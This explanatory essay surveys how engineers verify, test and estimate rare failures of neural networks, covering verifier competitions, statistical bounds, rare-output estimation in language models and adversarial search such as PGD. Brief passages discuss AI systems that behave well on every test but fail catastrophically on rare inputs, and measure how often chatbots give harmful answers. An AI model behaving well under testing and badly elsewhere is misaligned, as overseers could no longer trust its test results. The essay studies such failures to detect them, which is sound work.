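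The exact method could not handle the larger control networks in the same study. On the hardest of these tasks, PREMAP produced 1,002 pieces in 11 minutes and covered 79% of the set, short of its 90% target. The decision-tree method reached 90% with 136 boxes, but 0.3% of their volume was wrong. The study left out photographs, partly because regions of pixel values mean little to an engineer and partly because the older methods were already performing poorly.

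In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to photographs, but only to small patches of them. Their program, PREMAP2, estimates how many of the possible pixel patterns in a patch the network still classifies correctly. An engineer could use this estimate to see how a sticker on a traffic sign might affect the network's answer. The patches measured between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels, so at most 108 of an image's 3,072 values could vary. PREMAP2 splits on ReLU units because splitting on inputs works poorly even at this size.

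### The 2026 competition

The regular track of the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition had 3,373 checks, each testing one requirement on one network. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the requirement held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

Nearly a third of the checks come from one easy benchmark, a filter for sentences with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without it, the winner settled 91%. Results varied more between individual benchmarks:

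| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filter | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Encoded logical formulas | 2–100 | up to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
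| Vision transformers, photographs | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, had the most parameters of any network. The winner proved all 18 requirements for it, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers had about 1/2,000 as many, but the winner left 77 of their 200 requirements undecided. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, so tight bounds are harder to compute.

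The transformers were already heavily simplified, with two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation than usual, and they classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The competition's object detector was a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, and it worked on 52 × 52 pixel images. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a remaining challenge.

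These percentages don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on randomly chosen photographs. Some benchmark designers removed checks that a basic method could already prove. For the transformers, the designers also removed checks for which a standard attack found a counterexample. Most of the image benchmarks allowed at most a few minutes per check, so the winner might have settled more checks with more time.

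### Errors by the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Of the 13 tools in the regular track, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a late bug that made it submit invalid counterexamples. Most of NeuralSAT's errors came from the sentence filter. The winner's only error was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark containing hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. SobolBox's developer acknowledges that it reports some requirements as proved after a search that cannot prove them.

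The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. AI can evidently make verifiers much faster to develop, though the underlying problem is still NP-complete.

The count of wrong answers may be too low, because tools do not have to supply a checkable proof when they report that no counterexample exists. On the transformers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 checks, while the overall winner claimed 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample. Its claims may all be right, but the competition did not confirm them. The organisers would like to require checkable proofs in the long term.

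### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained networks?

In the competition, verifiers settled thousands of checks on trained networks, some of them large. This gives some support to the objection that hardness proofs about puzzle networks have little bearing on trained ones.

One reason is that most units can't switch between on and off within a small perturbation ball. If a unit is on for every image in the ball, or off for every image, the verifier never has to branch on it. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although it fails on exactly the same inputs. The winner still settled all 120 checks in the ReluSplitter benchmark, but another tool, Bright, settled only 82.

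Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a ball around each training image and penalises the network when these bounds allow a wrong class. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method. He then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image to check whether each classifier was right throughout the ball around each of 10,000 test images. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of these images for which α,β-CROWN proved that it was.

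| Images and allowed change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.01% |

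In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%) timed out, after using about 35 days of computing time. The most accurate of the six networks was the wide CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2 steps, and the timeouts leave its true robust accuracy anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%. The two CIFAR-10 networks with the fewest timeouts got more than 40% of ordinary test images wrong, whereas the best CIFAR-10 classifiers disagree with fewer than 1% of the labels.

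For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these checks, giving extra weight to the slow ones. The winning tool settled 38 of them. But four tools settled all 100 of the checks that encode logical formulas, the construction used in the hardness proofs. Those formulas had at most 100 variables, so the checks were small instances of a hard problem.

The objection is therefore right that NP-completeness does not show which trained networks are hard to verify. But verification can be hard outside artificial puzzles too. Even on networks trained to be verifiable, exact verifiers leave up to one check in seven undecided after 1,000 seconds.

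### What a proof covers

Most proofs for image classifiers cover a single ball around one known photograph, and many of these balls are tiny. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark on recognising indoor objects, the classifier's answer must stay the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning verifier settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 checks, but in normal use a robot's camera moves much farther than these checks cover.

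Running more proofs does not close the gap. A ball with a radius of 8 steps spans 17 of the 256 possible levels for each value, so covering every 32 × 32 colour image would take at least (256/17)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁶¹⁸ balls. Most of these would contain only noise, but nobody has a list of the rest.

The proof also assumes that the photograph's label is correct. If a frog is mislabelled "cat", a successful proof can mean that the classifier is wrong on every image in the ball.

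Rounding can also make a correct proof about a network fail to hold when the network runs on a computer. Many verifiers model a network with exact real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input, applies ReLU, subtracts 16,777,216, applies ReLU again and finally subtracts 0.5. For an input of 1, exact arithmetic gives 0.5, but 32-bit arithmetic gives −0.5, which changes the class.

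Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but many small rounding errors can flip the sign of a score very close to zero. The result can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the same weights may give different answers on two machines. A network that has been proved correct can therefore still fail when it runs, and a counterexample found on one machine may not work on another.

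The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this. They had allowed counterexamples to break the requirement's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but the result does not count against another tool that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software they chose.

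Some verifiers include rounding errors in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on a CPU. This protects the proof against those errors, but it still covers only the stated ball.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing a network's weights. Björklund and colleagues explain that it adds random noise to an input and repeats the prediction many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

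Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each value, and one class receives a share p of the answers, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same class for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The cloud then has to move by R before half of it crosses the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

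Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If the network assigns 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation that ε-ProVe uses for its boxes. This makes R about 3.8σ. More noise can increase R, but it also obscures the image and lowers accuracy.

The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks far too large for exact verifiers. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it to reach a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise before classification with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values alters each value by only about a third of a brightness step, though the change could also be concentrated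 in a few pixels.

The other 29% of images have no certificate at that distance. The smoothed classifier may get some of them wrong, others may have failing inputs nearby, and for others the guarantee may be too weak. The method does not distinguish between these cases or return counterexamples. Its guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network can still fail anywhere inside a certified ball.

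## What does testing say about the failures it did not find?

Random testing works on a network of any size because the engineer only has to run the network and judge its answers. Even a test that finds no failure puts an upper limit on how often the classifier fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of inputs, and an engineer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. By the same reasoning as for ε-ProVe's boxes, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, the engineer can rule out such a high p with 95% confidence after a run without failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

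p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that is 0.03%, or about one input in 3,300. At that rate, a service that classifies a billion images a day could make 300,000 errors a day. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is 6.9/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n.

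To show that a classifier fails at most once in a billion inputs, an engineer needs three billion tests without a failure. A chip that runs the network a million times per second would finish in 50 minutes, but a person checking one answer per second without a break would need 95 years. A classifier that only just meets the target would pass all three billion tests only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate about 58 times lower.

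The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so the rule works as well for large images as for small ones. Huang and colleagues apply similar statistics to perturbation balls in their work on ε-weakened robustness. They accept a ball if the share of it that fails is below a chosen ε, and they estimate that share from random points. They prove that deciding this exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Sampling avoids this difficulty by accepting a small chance of a wrong answer, but it needs more points as the true share approaches ε.

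But if 10,000 random images from a ball of 10³⁷⁸⁰ all pass, up to about 10³⁷⁷⁶ images in the ball may still fail.

### What breaks the bound

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 images are frames from 100 video clips, and the frames of each clip all pass or all fail together. The engineer has effectively run only 100 tests, so the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Picking the best of many classifiers causes a similar problem. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If an engineer tests 100 such classifiers, about five will pass by luck. The rule holds only for a classifier chosen before the test, so an engineer who picks one of the five needs to test it again on fresh images.

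The limit also holds only for images from the same source as the test images. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows snow, and the classifier gets a fifth of the snowy photographs wrong and all others right. Its failure rate is one in 50,000, so it has an 82% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If, in winter, 30% of photographs show snow, the failure rate rises to 6%. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the limit rises to at most 3k/n. Here k is 3,000, so the limit is 90%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

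The limit on the failure rate means very little against an attacker, who can send the same failing input every time. For example, the 20 million error-free tests on Gilmer's two spheres suggest that the network's failure rate is at most about 1.5 in 10 million, but an attacker could still find its errors by searching.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the judge overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

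### The chance of a new kind of failure

When a test does find failures, an engineer may want to know whether they include every kind. The codebreaker Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate for questions like this, which Good published in 1953. It says that the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of failures seen).

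Suppose an engineer sorts the 500 errors from a 10,000-image test by what went wrong, such as "frog on a pale background mistaken for a cat".

| Times the kind appeared | Kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Total | 84 | 500 |

The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 40/500, or 8%. The chance that the next test image reveals a new kind of failure is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

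We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 500 failures and checking whether its kind appears among the other 499. The kind is missing only if it appeared once in all 500, which is true for 40 of the failures. So if each failure in turn had been the last to arrive, 8% of them would have been of a new kind.

The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing, since one fairly common kind or a million very rare ones could account for the 8%. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds, which is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. In the example this is 40²/(2 × 20) = 40, so the engineer has probably seen at most about two thirds of the kinds.

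Software testers use the same idea for fuzzing, in which one program feeds many random inputs to another. Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, proposed in 2018 to treat fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species. A "species" can be a path that the tested program takes through its code. If 20 paths have been taken exactly once after a million random inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop, even if nothing has crashed yet. The estimate is less reliable for fuzzers that steer towards new paths, because their inputs no longer come from one fixed source.

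Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of a code path. The closest is the on/off pattern of the ReLU units, but in a large network almost every photograph produces a different pattern. Nearly every pattern appears only once, so the estimate is close to 100% however good the classifier is. People therefore have to define the kinds themselves, and the estimate depends on how finely they divide them.

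### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate p to within about 10%, an engineer needs to see around 100 failures, which takes about 100/p random tests. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 100 billion tests. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing likely failures more often and then correcting the estimate for that oversampling.

In the snow example, the engineer could test 500 snowy photographs and 500 others. About 100 of the snowy ones would fail. Snow is 5,000 times as common in this test as in the original source, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 50,000, which is correct. A thousand photographs drawn at random from the original source would probably have contained no failures.

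In general, let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the original source and q(x) its probability under the source that the engineer tests. The failure rate is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 if it does not.

The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every failing input. But if the classifier also fails on a rare kind of photograph that the engineer did not think of, the test will probably miss it. The estimate will then be too low, and the engineer will not be able to tell from the results.

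In high dimensions, p(x)/q(x) can also vary enormously. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of an image's 3,072 values, the ratio for the whole image is about 2 × 10¹³, so a handful of samples can dominate the estimate. The failures may also be spread over too many places. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers a handwritten-digit classifier with only two layers of 20 units and adds random noise to all 784 pixels of an image. An efficient q would concentrate on the most likely failing points, but even this small network has a huge number of them.

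### Multilevel splitting

Another method reaches rare failures in stages. It needs a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to failing, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The input fails when s(x) is zero or more. Between typical inputs and failures, the method places levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and uses

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

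Nine stages that each have a probability of 10% give one in a billion. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recounts, the method goes back to Kahn and Harris in 1951, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving software. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks:

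1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the level so that the top 10% of the inputs reach it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

For a rate of one in a billion, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Under ideal conditions, the result is about as accurate as one from 100 billion random tests.

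Webb's team first tried the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that the network violated 172 of 500 requirements and met the other 328. The team found a counterexample for each of the 172 and none for the rest. Ten billion random tests per requirement missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical run of the splitting method took about 3 seconds, while the random tests took about 3 minutes.

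The method also worked on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. Its estimates agreed with those from random testing wherever failures were common enough to check that way. Larger images needed more steps per copy, because the copies take longer to spread through a space with more dimensions.

If a network never fails, the level never reaches zero, so the program needs a rule for stopping. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it stopped once the estimate fell below a minimum of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and reported that minimum. This is far below any rate that matters for accidental failures. But even the smallest perturbation ball in that experiment, where each pixel can change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, contains at least 10¹¹⁰⁹ digital images, so a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ could still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ failing images. Webb and colleagues warn that the method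 may miss the ones an attacker would use.

Splitting also depends on the score rising gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. If a network fails only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a nearly correct pair of factors scores no higher than a random pair, so the levels don't guide the search toward the failure.

### Rare answers from small language models

Most recent work on rare failures concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular rare token. The models always output the token with the highest score, so each one is in effect a classifier with 48,262 classes.

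They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each model and source, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to measure each token's true probability. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would miss most of these tokens.

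Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One used gradients to find which input tokens make the target more likely and drew those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it could also find combinations of tokens.

The other two methods do not need to find an input that produces the target. Just before its last step, each model represents the input as 512 numbers. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each sampled input's 512 numbers into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target. The count is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The last method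 fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both forms of importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The form of importance sampling that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the form that uses a random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

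Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that do not search for failures. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. An engineer could estimate a failure rate this way without seeing a failure.

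Their methods would apply to an image classifier if someone could write down both the source of inputs and the rule for failure. This is possible for random noise around one labelled photograph, but nobody has a formula for how likely each ordinary photograph is or for its correct class.

### Newer methods

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) reported that, on the same models and over the same range of probabilities, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer would not have in practice. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

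Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the 512 internal numbers instead of the input text. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, splitting performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed best because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method also has to assume a distribution for the internal numbers, and some of its worst underestimates occurred because that distribution fit poorly.

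This approach could carry over to image classifiers, which also compute a last layer of internal numbers before they score the classes. But some of the simulated numbers may not correspond to any real image.

Other new methods deal with the randomness in a chatbot's answers. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

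To estimate such rates with fewer answers, they made the model less safe by altering its internal numbers, sampled answers from the altered model and reweighted them. This let them estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. By the rule of three, 500 harmless answers from the original model would have shown only that the rate was below 0.6%.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics to study a small model that writes children's stories. To find unusually difficult stories, the program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a preference for harder text. It then corrects for this preference.

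Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting. Their program pauses partway through writing many answers, groups them by how likely each seems to turn out badly, and gives rare groups more continuations. It then adjusts the weights so that each group counts as much as before. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, though a poor grouping makes it noisier.

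A photo classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, and it produces no partial answers to split. The randomness therefore has to come from the inputs, as it does in the experiments by Webb's team.

### Estimating failures from the weights

All these methods except the bell curve and Quadratic Logit Decomposition search for examples of the rare event, or for internal numbers that would produce it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to calculate failure rates from a network's structure instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector reports a catastrophe for one input in 10¹⁸. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ samples to estimate that rate. Someone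 who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately, with a few million samples in total.

The centre's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network's structure has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same time. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. It would be for a computer to use, and people might not understand it. The algorithm also has to handle a whole family of related questions, which rules out explanations that simply contain the answer.

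The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not defined formally. Roughly, this means the algorithm may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n binary digits as input and outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs. A statistician would normally infer that it nearly always outputs 1. But if the algorithm's only explanation of the network is a rough argument that its average output is 0, the algorithm is allowed to correct that average only for the 100 outputs it has seen, so its estimate is 100/2ⁿ. This rule is meant to protect against a network that behaves well on every test and badly on other inputs.

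The centre has achieved this for one type of network, wide MLPs with random weights, when the inputs follow a bell curve (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The method calculates how the numbers in each layer are distributed from the distribution in the layer before, without running any input through the network. For example, if a unit's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, its output after ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341. The method also tracks how the units vary together. In wide layers, each weighted sum combines many units, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and a few such statistics describe it well.

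The networks had 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The advantage was especially clear for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities almost 100 times lower.

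Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and a trained classifier's weights are not random. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, and think that finding the structure will probably require watching the training process. The Alignment Research Center also reported progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview from the center, says that nobody there fully understands even one non-trivial example of using learned structure to improve estimates, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

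### Correlations outside the network

A former member of the centre doubts that the plan can work. In the post *Low Probability Estimation*, the critic imagines an AI system that behaves catastrophically only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property appears in two in 10,000 messages. If the properties are independent, about eight in a trillion messages have all three. If they tend to appear in the same messages, the figure could be as high as two in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the messages people send, so analysing the network's weights may not reveal it.

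According to the critic, the centre usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. The critic spent a year there without working out what this means. The critic also notes that the centre's early method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, performed worse than importance sampling. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, even a perfect estimate would be so close to zero that training could not use it to remove the behaviour.

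The 2026 result weakens the complaint about early methods, because the newer method clearly beats sampling, but only on random networks. On correlations, the centre's overview differs from the answer the critic describes. It accepts that some facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with homework, have to come from data. It argues that engineers can reasonably learn about the inputs from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to look safe, while nothing has shaped the world to fool them.

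That seems right as a division of labour, but it doesn't solve the critic's example. With two messages of each kind in 10,000, the data contain almost no information about how often all three properties occur together. Any estimate would depend on assumptions about how messages are distributed, and the overview says the centre has spent very little time on this problem.

The difficulty arises for a classifier in ordinary use, but not for random noise around a single photograph, where the engineer chooses how the noise is distributed. If a classifier fails only on photographs that are dark, blurred and taken in snow, its failure rate in use depends on how often those conditions occur together.

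## How do tools search for individual failing inputs, and what do they miss?

Random testing mostly tries inputs that the classifier gets right. Search tools use the result for one input to choose the next, so they can take seconds to find a failing input that random testing might never find. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the classifier has no failures in the region searched, because the search may have been too weak to find them.

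### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for inputs that an image classifier gets wrong is projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires the network's weights, a labelled photograph x, and a radius ε that limits how far the search can move from x.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Calculate, for each of the image's values, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. These slopes together are the gradient. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.
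3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the class changes or the steps run out, then restart from another random point.

For a ball that limits each value separately, one round is

x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(gradient), x − ε, x + ε).

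For example, the search can find a failing input for the two-input network whose failing set consists of two triangles. The network outputs 1 when s = ReLU(x₁ − 0.25) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) − 0.5 is positive, but the correct answer is 1 only when the inputs add up to more than 1. The search starts at (0.7, 0.1), where s is −0.05 and the network is right. The second ReLU is 0 there, so only x₁ affects s. With ε = 0.08 and steps of 0.04, the search moves first to (0.74, 0.1), where s is −0.01, and then to (0.78, 0.1), where s is 0.03 and the network wrongly outputs 1. A third step would take x₁ to 0.82, outside the ball, and the projection would return it to 0.78.

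With only two input values, random points would have found this failure almost as fast, but the gradient helps much more with 3,072. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on every value. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes only as much as if √3,072 ≈ 55 values had moved in the same useful direction. A gradient step moves all 3,072 values in the useful direction, so it changes the score about 55 times as much.

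Someone without the weights can still search for failing inputs. Square Attack, for example, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the class scores closer to an error. They can also train a substitute network on similar data, run PGD on it, and try the results on the target. This often works because different networks tend to share adversarial examples.

### Fuzzing guided by coverage

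Fuzzers for ordinary software can steer towards new code paths, but a neural network runs all its code on every input. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, therefore track its units instead. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the percentage of units that at least one test input activates. Their program DeepXplore uses it as follows:

1. Take a photograph and a change that should not affect its class, such as brightening.
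2. Choose a unit and use the gradient to find which changes to the pixels would activate it.
3. Adjust the result until it is a realistic example of the permitted change. Brightening, for instance, has to raise every pixel by the same amount.
4. Run the network on the new image and report an error if its class has changed.

A related program, DeepTest, adds fog or rain to road scenes and checks a driving network's steering. More than one steering angle can be correct for a scene, so DeepTest reports an error only when the network's angle differs from the human driver's by much more than the network's usual error on unaltered scenes. It can therefore miss smaller errors, and tightening the threshold to catch them produces false alarms.

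These tools and the team's verifiers found thousands of errors, including some in commercial vision systems from Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their testing tools may miss errors, even for one photograph and one kind of change.

High coverage is weak evidence too. In the small network above, the input (0.6, 0.6) activates both units, and the network classifies it correctly. This one test gives 100% coverage, but the network still fails on a sixteenth of the square, always where exactly one unit is on.

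For some kinds of change to an image, a program can test every possible result. Pixel values and positions are whole numbers, so rotating a photograph produces only finitely many different images. The VeriVis program needs to check at most n³ angles for an image with n pixels, which is about a billion for a 32 × 32 image. Checking them all finds every failure, but only for one photograph and one kind of change.

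### Search through an image generator

PGD usually returns a photograph with faint, carefully arranged noise, which a camera would be very unlikely to produce. To find failures that look more natural, a search can work through an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent, into a picture. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested a search of this kind:

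1. Generate a small picture from a latent.
2. Paste it into photographs, varying details such as its position.
3. Use the gradient to find how changing the latent would raise the classifier's score for a chosen wrong class.
4. Change the latent accordingly and repeat.

The result is a patch that misleads the classifier in many photographs, and a person may recognise what it shows. But people often find such patches hard to describe, and the classifier may be reacting to a detail they do not notice. Casper's team therefore added a second method to find natural images that mislead the classifier when pasted into other photographs.

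A generator can also produce complete images, but these come without labels, so someone has to judge every result. For example, a search for frogs that the classifier calls cats may gradually turn the frog into a cat, and the classifier is then right to call it a cat.

| Search | Needs | Failures it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Weights, a labelled photograph and a ball | Those outside the ball, or where the gradient does not lead |
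| Square Attack | Class scores, a labelled photograph and a ball | Those outside the ball, and in practice those in very small regions |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Access to the units, and changes that preserve the class | Those that the permitted changes do not produce |
| Generator search | A generator, a judge and usually the weights | Those that the generator cannot draw |

None of these methods could find a failure that requires the factors of RSA-2048.

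### Why a failed search proves little

PGD searches for inputs with a higher loss, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If the network's confidences are 40%, 30% and 30%, its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If they are 45%, 50% and 5%, its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. PGD can therefore move away from a misclassified image toward a correctly classified one.

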